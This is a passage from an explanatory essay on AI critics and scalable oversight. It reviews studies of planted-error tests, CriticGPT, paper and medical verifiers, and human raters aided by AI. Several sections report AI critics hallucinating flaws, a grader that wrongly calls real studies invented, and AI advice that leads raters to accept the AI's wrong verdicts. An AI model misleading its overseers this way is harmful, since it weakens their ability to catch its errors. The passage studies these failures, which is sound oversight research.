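A critic can settle some of these questions by checking the response against the request. The user in the mountain hut asked about cooking time, so a critic has reason to object to praise for the question, which does nothing to answer it. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a user wanted a love poem of 12 to 16 lines. After an ambitious critique from the larger critic, the revision had 17 lines, which anyone can confirm by counting. But a critic can't tell from the request whether comparing love to a river is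 trite.

*Rubrics*, lists of requirements for a text, can make more of the standard explicit. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) generates a separate rubric for each writing task. The answering model sees this rubric before writing and is rewarded according to it. EnGRICH's checklists are similar but derive from human critiques. Using the same rubric for every task seems to help less. When Soumik gave judges five general criteria, such as clarity and completeness, the judges' agreement with human preferences changed by −1 to +2 percentage points.

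Even with a good rubric, a model acting as judge can be lenient towards its own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that this bias could shift a model's score by up to 10 points on rubrics for medical advice. It affected requirements about communication more than those about accuracy. On a separate test of instruction following, a majority vote among five judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

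When neither the request nor a rubric settles a question of style, disagreement among readers limits how often a critic can agree with them. If 60% of readers dislike a friendly opening, a critic that knows nothing about the individual reader can agree with at most 60% of them. The five raters in Stahl and colleagues' study reached an agreement of 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging their ratings gives a steadier training target, but that target reflects the taste of an average reader.

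The difficulty varies across aspects of a critique. In that study, the predictors' scores correlated at 0.87 with human ratings of whether feedback was specific to the story, but at only 0.54 with ratings of whether it addressed the biggest problem. A critic can therefore get a fairly reliable reward for making specific comments, but a much less reliable one for addressing the most important problem.

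## Tests on answers with known errors

The most direct way to test a critic is to give it answers with known errors. Researchers either plant errors in good answers or collect errors that experts have confirmed, then count how many of them the critic mentions. To count false alarms, they also run the critic on answers they believe to be sound, or ask an expert to check the complaints that match no known error.

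Such a test measures recall only for the kinds of error on the list, not for other kinds or for natural errors that nobody has noticed yet. The list can also be wrong. In a study described in *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, PhD-level specialists checked claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers had mixed in claims whose answers they already knew, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. A critic that contradicts an expert's answer key may therefore be right.

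### Why most flags can be wrong

A test set often contains about as many flawed answers as sound ones. In everyday use, flawed answers may be much rarer, and this changes how far anyone can trust a critic's warnings. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are flawed, and that a critic flags 80% of the flawed answers and 10% of the sound ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
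| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags are right, a precision of 30%. On a test set with 500 flawed and 500 sound answers, the same critic would raise 400 correct flags and 50 false ones, a precision of 89%. In general, if a share b of the answers is flawed, and the critic flags a share r of the flawed answers and a share f of the sound ones, then

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

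When flaws are rare, raising recall does little to improve precision. A critic that flagged all 50 flawed answers but still flagged 10% of the sound ones would have a precision of 34%. If its recall stayed at 80% but it flagged only 1% of the sound answers, its precision would be 81%.

The flags in the first example are still useful. A flagged answer is about six times as likely to be flawed as an average one, and only 1.2% of the unflagged answers contain a flaw. Whether that justifies checking 95 sound answers depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do.

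### CriticGPT against paid reviewers

OpenAI trained CriticGPT on contractors' rankings of critiques. In an early comparison of a critic with paid code reviewers, McAleese and colleagues tested it on two sets of programs. One contained bugs that contractors had planted and the team had kept out of the training data. The other contained natural bugs from ChatGPT's answers, each of which had led a rater to give the answer a low score and describe a clear problem.

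Contractors from the pool OpenAI used for training ChatGPT reviewed the same programs. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code and consult manuals. Other contractors, who had a description of the known bug, then compared the human and machine critiques without knowing who had written them.

The contractors preferred the models' critiques to the human reviewers' critiques more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on natural bugs, where 50% would mean no preference. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT also each caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did.

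The critics' lead may be smaller on natural bugs partly because CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs and because people had already caught every bug in the natural set. The lead on planted bugs is more impressive because contractors had checked those bugs against an earlier critic.

McAleese and colleagues also read the human critiques to find out why people did worse. The main reason was that reviewers working alone made fewer comments. The second was that they often didn't know a particular Python library, and the third was that some bugs were hard to spot. The first reason makes the critic models' advantage less clear-cut, because longer critiques have higher recall but lower precision. The models' critiques contained many more nitpicks and hallucinated flaws than the human ones, and the models that hallucinated more bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

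The estimate that CriticGPT's training was equivalent to about 30 times more pre-training compute is also based on planted bugs. The team measured how often critics of several sizes missed such a bug and extrapolated the trend to larger models, a method they call naive.

Another experiment tested CriticGPT on errors that had not been identified beforehand. CriticGPT examined ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of them unrelated to code. Whenever it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

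The critic thus led people to hundreds of problems that the first rater had apparently missed. However, the two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported something, and some contractors may have accepted a critique too readily. About three quarters of the critic's reports did not persuade a contractor that anything serious was wrong. A high share of unhelpful reports is to be expected, because few answers that have already passed a check contain serious flaws.

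These tests used short, single-file programs. McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs that arise from the interaction of many distant lines, which are harder to pinpoint and explain.

### Errors in research papers

By 2026, general models working from instructions could find most of the known errors in much longer documents. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott studied this for economics in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026). Their project had used AI to write 1,000 papers evaluating policies around the world, far more than they could afford to have experts review, so they needed automated reviewers, which they call verifiers, and a way to test them.

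The benchmark is based on CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), a codebook of the errors that a policy evaluation can contain. A paper might claim, for example, that it used census data and a certain regression method, and that a policy raised some outcome by 15 percentage points. Each of these claims is either true or false, so a verifier should be able to catch an error in any of them. The benchmark measures how often a verifier detects the types of errors in the codebook.

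Recall on papers with a single error rose quickly. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months before the September 2026 report, found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July 2026, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest cost of reaching 50% recall also fell by a factor of about 90 within a year, and neither improvement required training a special critic.

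The 99% figure was measured under favourable conditions. Recall fell when a paper contained several errors, as a poor paper probably does, and not all the newest models had yet been tested on papers with two errors. The verifiers' stated confidence was also too unreliable to use for deciding which papers a person could safely skip.

Precision needed a separate test, because a complaint that matches no known error may still be valid. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge the complaints made by Codex 5.5 high, an earlier model that had the best recall when they selected it. The 99% recall came from a newer model, which could have gained some of its recall by making more complaints. Only a precision test of that model would show whether it did.

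*Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), an article in the Russian science magazine N + 1, describes a similar test with papers about clinical trials. A team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave 15 models two sets of papers. The first came from an older study of 607 human reviewers. The second had the same 14 types of error but consisted of trials published in 2026, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. The models' average recall ranged from 53% to 99%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the highest, compared with about 27% for people. Two language models marked the responses against a fixed answer key. These are again recall figures, so they do not show how many sound passages the models criticised.

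### Errors in medical answers

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, used language models to plant single errors of 13 types in medical answers by OpenAI's o3. The errors included wrong doses, invented studies and advice to wait when a patient needed urgent care. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined a sample and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

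The team first tested the usual way of grading such answers, in which a model checks them against a rubric. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, the grader gave the sound and erroneous versions the same score in 58% of pairs. It scored the original higher in 31% and the version with the planted error higher in 11%. For about two thirds of the planted errors, and 95% of those that involved invented evidence, the rubric had no question-specific criterion that covered the changed content. Critics rewarded in training for covering a checklist may likewise miss errors that the checklist's author did not anticipate.

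The researchers then tried a fact-checker on 380 pairs that the rubrics had failed to tell apart. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, split each answer into about 32 claims, searched the web for each one and decided whether the results supported it. It picked out 88.7% of the planted errors as claims to check and called 87.5% of those unsupported, so it caught 78% of the errors. But it also called 55% of the original passages, without the planted errors, unsupported. That share ranged from 40% to 64% across the 11 types of error.

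The counts for some of the types, worked out from the reported percentages, are:

| Type of planted error | Pairs | Planted error flagged | Original passage flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 35 | 35 | 19 |
| Wrong dose | 36 | 30 | 20 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 35 | 28 | 14 |
| Urgent case treated as harmless | 29 | 20 | 18 |
| Wrong threshold for treatment | 36 | 22 | 19 |
| All 11 types | 380 | 295 | 210 |

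For wrong thresholds, such as a mistaken blood-pressure target, the checker flagged the planted error barely more often than the original passage, so its 61% recall for this type is weak evidence that it can recognise the error. Some of the flags on original passages may have been correct, since nobody had checked o3's original answers for errors. Farrow and colleagues treat the experiment as a prototype and suggest that a reliable medical library would work better than a general web search.

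Another of their experiments shows that a low false-alarm rate can also be misleading. The researchers added each type of error to the rubric as an explicit criterion. The grader then detected 91% of the invented studies and raised the same complaint about only 1% of the original answers. But when the researchers replaced 30 of the invented studies with real ones published after 2024, the grader still called 29 of them invented, in some cases because it treated 2026 as a future date. It also rejected 8 of 10 real studies from before 2024.

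The grader had apparently not learned to tell real studies from invented ones, and was reacting to citations it did not recognise. This did not show up on the original answers because they lacked the added citations. A fair test for false alarms needs sound answers that differ from the flawed ones only in lacking the error.

### Naming the flaw in a chain of reasoning

Many tests record only whether a critic calls an answer flawed, not whether it found the actual flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides longer solutions in which experts have marked or described the errors. The subjects include medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an artificial language based on logic. Some of the errors occurred naturally, and others were inserted deliberately by experts or by models instructed to do so.

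Eight models gave a verdict on each solution and described any error they found. A Claude model then decided whether the description matched the expert's. The table gives the best score for each task on five of the sets:

| Material | Verdict (F1) | Flaw named correctly | Comparison for naming the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34%, one clinician |
| Graduate-level science questions | 0.80 | 69% | 79%, o3 with the labelled solutions |
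| Questions about theorems | 0.87 | 87% | 91%, o3 with the labelled solutions |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 77% | 60%, human experts |
| Arguments with the right verdict but wrong reasons | – | 40% | 26%, human experts |

The F1 scores measure how well a model recognises sound solutions. On the science and theorem sets, a model that approved every solution would get 0.67. On the science questions, GPT-4o judged solutions about as accurately as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini did, but it was worse at identifying the error.

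For science and theorems, the comparison shows how well o3 located the first error when given both the correct and the flawed solution. Even then, it disagreed with the experts in 21% of science cases and 9% of theorem cases, because it is sometimes debatable where an argument first goes wrong. The best models were close to this practical limit on theorems and further from it on science questions.

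The last row of the table matters most for judging other critics. It covers arguments with a correct conclusion about whether a program worked but faulty reasoning. The best model matched the experts' description of the fault in only 40% of cases, and individual experts agreed with one another even less often. A correct conclusion seems to make models and people less likely to notice bad reasoning, though the low agreement also suggests that some faults were ambiguous.

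These models all date from 2024 and 2025, so the best models of late 2026 would probably score much higher. The gap between scores for verdicts and for explanations is the more lasting finding, though it is partly due to the marking, since a model gets no credit for describing a real flaw that differs from the one in the answer key.

### Judgement without a known error

Some weaknesses are a matter of judgement. A research proposal may contain no false statements and still be a poor use of six months. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can recognise the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5.

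Baig and colleagues had no planted errors to use as a standard, so they built one from the researchers' opinions. At first, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time. After the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement rose to 68% among preferences reported with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences with a score difference of at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs of proposals, on which they estimate that another expert would agree with the label 77% of the time.

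Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60%. The other models scored within the range that guessing could produce, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also appears, from its name, to be the model that scored 99% on CRED. Each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the benchmark cannot rank the models reliably. Models have evidently not improved as much here as they have at finding definite errors, but Baig and colleagues think that future models could match human researchers.

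One reason may be that the models apply a different standard from the researchers. Under the rubric given to both, they were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models often judged by that anyway. On the 74 pairs in which the two proposals came from different questions, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. When the researchers hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed the models' stated preference by up to 25 points.

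A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had made a serious effort. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, while Fable 5 wrote relatively little and could not search the web. More effort does seem to help Fable 5, which scored 48% on its lowest effort setting and 60% on its highest. The objection also applies to the labels, because ten minutes may be too short to discover why a plausible project would fail.

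Experimental results offer a standard that does not depend on opinion. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and let them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding model carried out. The score depends on how much computation a model needs to match the best human expert on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. Designing experiments is a different skill from judging a written proposal, since the model can correct itself after each result. Still, this result is a reason not to treat the scores on TASTE as proof that models lack research judgement. Models predicted the preferences of a small group of researchers poorly on that test, but nobody has yet carried out the 92 pairs of projects to see which preferences were right.

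## Experiments in which raters list flaws with a critic's help

A critic that finds most errors on its own does not necessarily make a rater more reliable. The rater may delete a correct comment, believe a false one, or stop searching after seeing the critic's list. Several experiments have studied this by asking people to list every flaw they can find, some with a critic's comments and some without. A critic's help can easily make these lists longer, so the experimenters also need to check whether the added flaws are real.

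### Flaws in summaries

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues had raters look for flaws in topic-based summaries. They used passages longer than any in the critic's training data because they expected help to matter more on longer passages. Each question had one summary written by the model, one written honestly by a contractor, and one in which the same contractor deliberately included a flaw that was hard to spot. Each summary went to one rater with the critic's help and one without, which made six conditions with a different rater in each.

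Raters who had help saw up to eight critiques from the model, ranked by the model's own estimate of their helpfulness. They could click a button to copy a critique into their list and then edit it. Raters had no time limit.

With help, raters listed about 50% more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional flaws were minor and concerned missing content, but the numbers of severe flaws and factual errors also rose.

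Raters with a critic's help edited only 15% of the critiques they copied. They copied about as many critiques as unaided raters found flaws. Their lists were only about 50% longer than those of unaided raters, so they must have written roughly half as many entries of their own.

Critiques hardly changed how long raters took. In an earlier test, raters without critiques took 6.3 minutes and found 0.74 flaws per summary. With four critiques they took 5.8 minutes and found 1.06 flaws, and with eight they took 6.3 minutes and found 1.31. Adding supporting quotations to the critiques saved a little under a minute but did not help raters find more flaws. Highlighting wording that the critique shared with the text saved almost as much time.

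### Why the experiment needed hidden flaws

Longer lists and lower ratings could mean that the critic revealed real flaws or that it persuaded raters to object to good summaries. The deliberately misleading summaries can distinguish these explanations, because the contractor who hid a flaw in a summary recorded it and later checked whether the raters had found it. A persuasive but false critique cannot increase the share of hidden flaws that raters find. The contractor also judged whether each of the raters' critiques was valid.

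| Misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid critiques per summary | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

The first two percentages each have a standard error of five points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The critic's help therefore led raters to real flaws they would otherwise have missed, although more than half still missed the hidden one.

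The last row follows from the two above it. Precision hardly fell, but the lists were longer, so they contained more invalid critiques. A single contractor judged validity for each summary, so these judgements are less certain than the check for the hidden flaw.

The critic had learned from critiques written by the same pool of raters, so it may mainly have reminded people of flaws their colleagues would have noticed. Saunders and colleagues describe the effect as making raters more careful. They also note that the task was fairly easy, since people needed at most about ten minutes for a summary. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how much a critic would help with answers that nobody in the pool could evaluate alone.

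### Code review with CriticGPT

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues tried a harder task, the code reviews that took experienced contractors about fifty minutes each. For the human-critic teams, the researchers filled in the review form with CriticGPT's comments before the contractor began. Contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited them or added their own.

Other contractors then compared the reviews without knowing who had written them. On natural bugs, contractors with CriticGPT wrote much more thorough reviews than contractors alone, missing fewer clear and severe problems. The teams' reviews contained more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than those of people working alone, but fewer than CriticGPT's own, mainly because the contractors deleted some of its comments. The teams were not more thorough than CriticGPT alone.

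The teams also combined thoroughness and precision better than CriticGPT did at any length setting tested. The contractors therefore deleted the right comments often enough to do better than a setting that favours shorter critiques.

When judging overall quality, contractors preferred the team's reviews to an unaided person's 60.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for reviews by CriticGPT alone. The margins of error overlap, so these figures are not evidence that contractors valued the team's reviews more than CriticGPT's.

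OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) announced that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The corresponding figure in the paper measures which of two reviews another contractor preferred, not whether the verdicts were correct. The people who wrote the reviews, those who compared them and those whose ratings had trained CriticGPT all came from the same pool. Nobody rated their own review, but a preference common in the pool could have influenced both the critic and the comparison.

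### A critic that finds less than people do

An independent experiment on code gave a less encouraging result. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 issues in small Java and Python programs, ranging from duplicated code and misleading documentation to logic errors. They analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers, who had an average of 11 years' programming experience. For a third of the reviews, the developers had no earlier review to work from, and for another third they started from a review by GPT-4. For the rest, they started from a review that named every planted issue, which the researchers had written but presented as the work of an AI.

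| Starting point | Issues reported, average | Planted issues found, median | Different lines commented on, all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7 | 50% | 484 |
| GPT-4's review | 11.8 | 50% | 371 |
| Review naming every planted issue | 9.6 | 100% | 407 |

With GPT-4's review, developers reported about four more issues but found no more of the planted ones. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2. Among the other issues, those that people found unaided averaged 1.8 and those that GPT-4 suggested averaged 1.6. GPT-4 missed some serious errors, such as a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

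GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If developers had kept all of these and searched as well as they did alone, they would have found around 70%, assuming that they and GPT-4 noticed issues independently. The figure would be lower if both tended to notice the same issues, but developers also commented on fewer lines, concentrating on the places GPT-4 had pointed out, which suggests that they searched less.

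The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. If half of unaided developers find an issue, the true share who find it with GPT-4's review could be anywhere from about 33% to 66%, based on the standard error in the paper's statistical model.

Much of the difference from the CriticGPT experiment's results probably comes from the critics. CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than contractors did, while GPT-4's reviews in this experiment contained fewer of the planted issues than developers typically found alone. When developers received the complete review, they kept nearly everything in it, but they still saved no time because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

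### Professional translators

In translation, raters often mark each error in a text before giving it a score. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had GPT-4 mark errors in advance for professional translators. The translators marked 0.45 errors per segment without help and 1.63 with it, while GPT-4 alone marked 1.51. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, describe the translators' increase as a gain in recall. That may be right, but some of the additional errors may have been false alarms that the translators left in, because GPT-4 was meant to mark too much rather than too little.

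Zouhar and colleagues also tested whether help made translators careless. They put nonsense in some translations, such as a sudden mention of squirrels, and left it unmarked. Translators with help marked the nonsense in 71% of cases, and those without help did so in 56%. In the code experiment, by contrast, people seemed to search less beyond the AI's suggestions, though nonsense is much easier to notice than a subtle bug.

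In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) used more cautious systems, which marked far fewer errors than people did. Translators kept about 48% of the systems' marks unchanged, altered 23 to 28% and deleted 25 to 29%, depending on the language pair. They also marked errors the systems had missed, roughly twice as many as the systems had marked.

The final lists were about 2.5 to 2.8 times as long as the systems' lists. Translators working alone had marked 2.7 times as many errors as the systems, so the systems' help apparently did not lead them to list more errors. It did seem to improve the lists, which agreed better with lists that people had already checked a second time. The work also took 2 to 12% less time.

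Riley and colleagues also inserted false errors into lists made by people, marking correct words as seriously wrong. The translators, who did not know where any list came from, left 13% of the false errors unchanged for one language pair and 25% for the other. The median translator kept 9% or 13.5%, depending on the language pair, but one kept 79%. A developer who uses critics to help raters would therefore need to test each rater with false comments, because an average could hide a few people who approve almost anything.

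### From longer lists to better training

Finding more flaws does not guarantee that raters will judge answers better. Saunders and colleagues had first tried asking raters to choose between two answers, but the model's critiques helped only slightly, and the improvement could have been due to chance. McAleese and colleagues likewise found no significant benefit when contractors had to pick the program that worked.

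RLHF also depends mainly on how raters rank answers to the same question. If a critic lowered every rating by 0.7 points, the average drop for the model's summaries, the ranking would stay the same and the answering model would learn nothing new. The critic's help improves training only if it exposes more flaws, or more serious ones, in the worse answer than in the better one.

McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would be to train one model on ratings made with a critic's help and another on ratings made without it, then compare the programs they write. They considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training. They also warn that critics could introduce consistent biases, which might make the trained model worse. OpenAI said in June 2024 that it was starting to bring such critics into its rating process, but no published study appears to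 have made the comparison.

No one appears to have repeated either OpenAI experiment with a critic from 2025 or 2026. Riley and colleagues published their study in October 2025 but used systems based on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Almaghout and colleagues tested newer models in 2026 and suggest combining them with human raters, but did not try it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still relies on the experiment with 29 developers for controlled evidence on code review with AI help. Current critics find far more errors than the critics in these experiments did, so the old figures probably underestimate how many real flaws a rater with help would list today. It is harder to predict whether raters would still catch the critic's mistakes, since those mistakes may now be rarer and more convincing.

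*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial in which 50 students will review scientific work. Each student will first write and submit a review alone. Some will then receive AI feedback, while the others continue without help for the same length of time. Tufano and colleagues had recommended showing people AI reviews only after they have submitted their own, so that the AI cannot influence what they look for.

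Giving both groups more time also matters, because people find more errors just by looking again. When Riley and colleagues' translators rechecked their own earlier lists without AI help, they added 30 to 41% as many errors as they had originally marked.

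## Experiments in which raters give a verdict with AI help

Judging whether an answer is right is a single decision, so wrong help from a critic can turn a correct verdict into a mistake. When raters list flaws instead, they can include a false comment and the rest of the list can still be useful. Experiments on verdicts can therefore reveal harm that would be missed if raters were only seen to list more flaws.

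*Over-reliance* means following AI help when it is wrong and so judging worse than one would alone. *Under-reliance* means failing to use help that is right. Researchers measure both by splitting the items according to whether the AI was right, then comparing raters' accuracy with and without help in each group. If the AI is right on a share a of the items, then

change in accuracy = a × change when the AI is right + (1 − a) × change when the AI is wrong.

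AI help usually makes the first change positive, and over-reliance on it makes the second negative, so the overall change can be close to zero even when both are large.

In the main experiments, the help consisted of fact-checks, candidate answers or subtasks rather than critiques from a trained critic, so the results show how people treat AI advice in general. A critic's comments might do less harm if they point to something the rater can check quickly.

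### Nine kinds of help with fact-checking

In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers checked 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the standard.

The help came from a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from fact-checks written by people. It worked in five steps:

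1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for evidence on each claim.
3. Copy the most relevant quotations word for word.
4. Explain whether the evidence supports each claim.
5. Give a verdict on the whole sentence.

The researchers ran this fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and took the majority verdict, which was right for 87.7% of the sentences. A person working alone was right 75.1% of the time on average.

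People could still improve on the AI, because it made many of its mistakes on sentences where its runs disagreed. Its *confidence* was the share of valid runs that gave the majority verdict. Sentences below the 62% cut-off went to people, and the AI's verdict stood for the rest. On average, about 33 of the 50 runs had a valid format. With 33 valid runs, the AI's verdict stood if 21 agreed (64%), but the sentence went to people if only 20 did (61%).

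This rule sent 280 sentences to people. The AI was right on 60.5% of them, and a majority vote among the raters was right on 71.3%. The difference is about 30 sentences, which raises accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

They then tested whether AI help improved people's accuracy on these difficult sentences. One group of raters worked alone, and nine others each saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows individual raters' average accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the ten groups. The 45% figure can be calculated from the others in its row.

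| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Only search results with quotations clearly raised raters' overall accuracy. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters more when the AI was right, but lowered their accuracy by about 16 percentage points when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also led to over-reliance, even without the reasoning. A verdict by itself lowered accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong, but that drop could be due to chance.

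The raters relied on the AI too much even though the instructions and the display warned them that it could be mistaken. In a further test, raters received a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their verdicts right. Among raters without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. Even with the bonus, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much worse on those sentences than raters without help.

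### Why quotations did less harm

A quotation saves the rater some searching, but the rater still has to draw the conclusion. Suppose a rater has to check the claim that water boils at about 80 °C at 3,000 metres. The AI finds a table that gives 90 °C for that altitude, but it reads the wrong row and calls the claim accurate. A rater who sees only the quoted table may notice the conflict, while one who also sees a fluent explanation and a verdict has less reason to read the table closely.

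The example also shows a weakness in the measurement. Jain and colleagues count the AI as wrong when its final verdict is wrong, even if the quotations it gave are sound. Raters who saw only quotations may often have had good evidence about the sentences in the "AI wrong" column, so the result doesn't show that people would resist misleading quotations.

The results also depend on which sentences were chosen. The AI's verdict was wrong on almost 40% of the 280 sentences because the rule had selected those where the AI was unsure. On sentences where the AI was more confident, some of the fuller kinds of help worked better than quotations alone, but the AI was so accurate on those sentences that it did better without people.

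One group saw a short debate of two complete fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. These raters did not over-rely on the AI, but it didn't help them either. Their accuracy was 64.9%, compared with 67.3% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. They had to read twice as much text as any other group and may have ignored it. The AI had also never been trained to argue for an assigned side, so this was a weak test of debate.

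### What happened when raters had practice

The researchers repeated the version with quotations, collecting more ratings for each sentence so that they could take a majority vote. The vote was right for 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave an accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help.

The second run was open to people who had taken part before, so some of the two-point gain may come from practice. A later round makes this more likely. By then, the average accuracy of unassisted raters on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. When the work was divided between raters and the AI, accuracy was 90.3% if the raters had no help and 90.5% if they had quotations, so the benefit of the quotations had almost disappeared.

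Seeing the AI's entire output, including its confidence, now lowered practised raters' accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. This is probably because practised raters can find good evidence themselves, so quotations add little, and because they have more correct judgements for a wrong verdict to overturn. Testing a critic on beginners could therefore mislead a developer about its effect on experienced staff.

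### How gains and losses cancel out

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of tasks in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. In July and August 2026, they collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. Raters decided, for example, whether a message from an AI was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or which of two replies a user had preferred.

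Three people judged each item without help, and three more judged it with each of two kinds of help:

- **Candidate answers.** Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. Raters saw them in random order, without the model's ranking or confidence.
- **Subtasks.** Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions. It filled in the answers it was confident about and left the others to the rater.

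The most common answer among the three raters was right for 62.5% of the items without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. From these totals, help seems to make little difference. Splitting the items by whether Sonnet had answered them correctly gives a different picture:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of items | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |
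| Accuracy without help | 76.3% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy with candidate answers | 83.6% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| Change in points | +7.3 | −16.1 | −0.8 |
| Share × change | +4.8 | −5.6 | −0.8 |

Seeing candidate answers lowered raters' accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong by more than twice as much as it raised their accuracy on the others. But Sonnet was right almost twice as often as it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Raters with candidate answers got about 190 more items right where Sonnet was right and about 220 fewer where it was wrong.

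Subtasks had similar effects. Accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on items Gemini got wrong and rose by 11.5 points on items it got right. Weighted by the number of items in each group, these changes are −5.3 and +7.3 points, which add up to the overall gain of two points.

The loss matters more for oversight than the total suggests, because a rater who agrees with the AI when it is right adds nothing to what the AI would have achieved alone. Unassisted raters corrected Sonnet on 12.7% of all items, but raters given candidate answers did so on only about 7%.

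A more accurate AI would make this loss harder to see. If the AI were right 95% of the time and the two effects stayed the same size, AI help would raise raters' overall accuracy by about six points, but raters would still catch far fewer of the AI's mistakes than they would alone.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational because they recruited the raters for each condition in separate studies and have no record of random assignment. Differences between the groups may therefore explain part of the result. The effect also varied by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, but candidate answers lowered it by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions.

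That large drop is partly because Sonnet could search the web when it answered the factual questions itself, but not when it wrote candidate answers for raters. Some of the help was therefore wrong even where the table counts Sonnet as right, so the gain in the first column is probably an underestimate.

### How raters were led astray

Seeing Sonnet's other candidate answers rarely helped raters when its first choice was wrong. When Sonnet ranked a wrong answer first and the right one lower, only 11% of raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one on the deception task, and 16% did on the task about preferred replies. Raters could not see the ranking, so they probably found Sonnet's reasons for the wrong answer more convincing.

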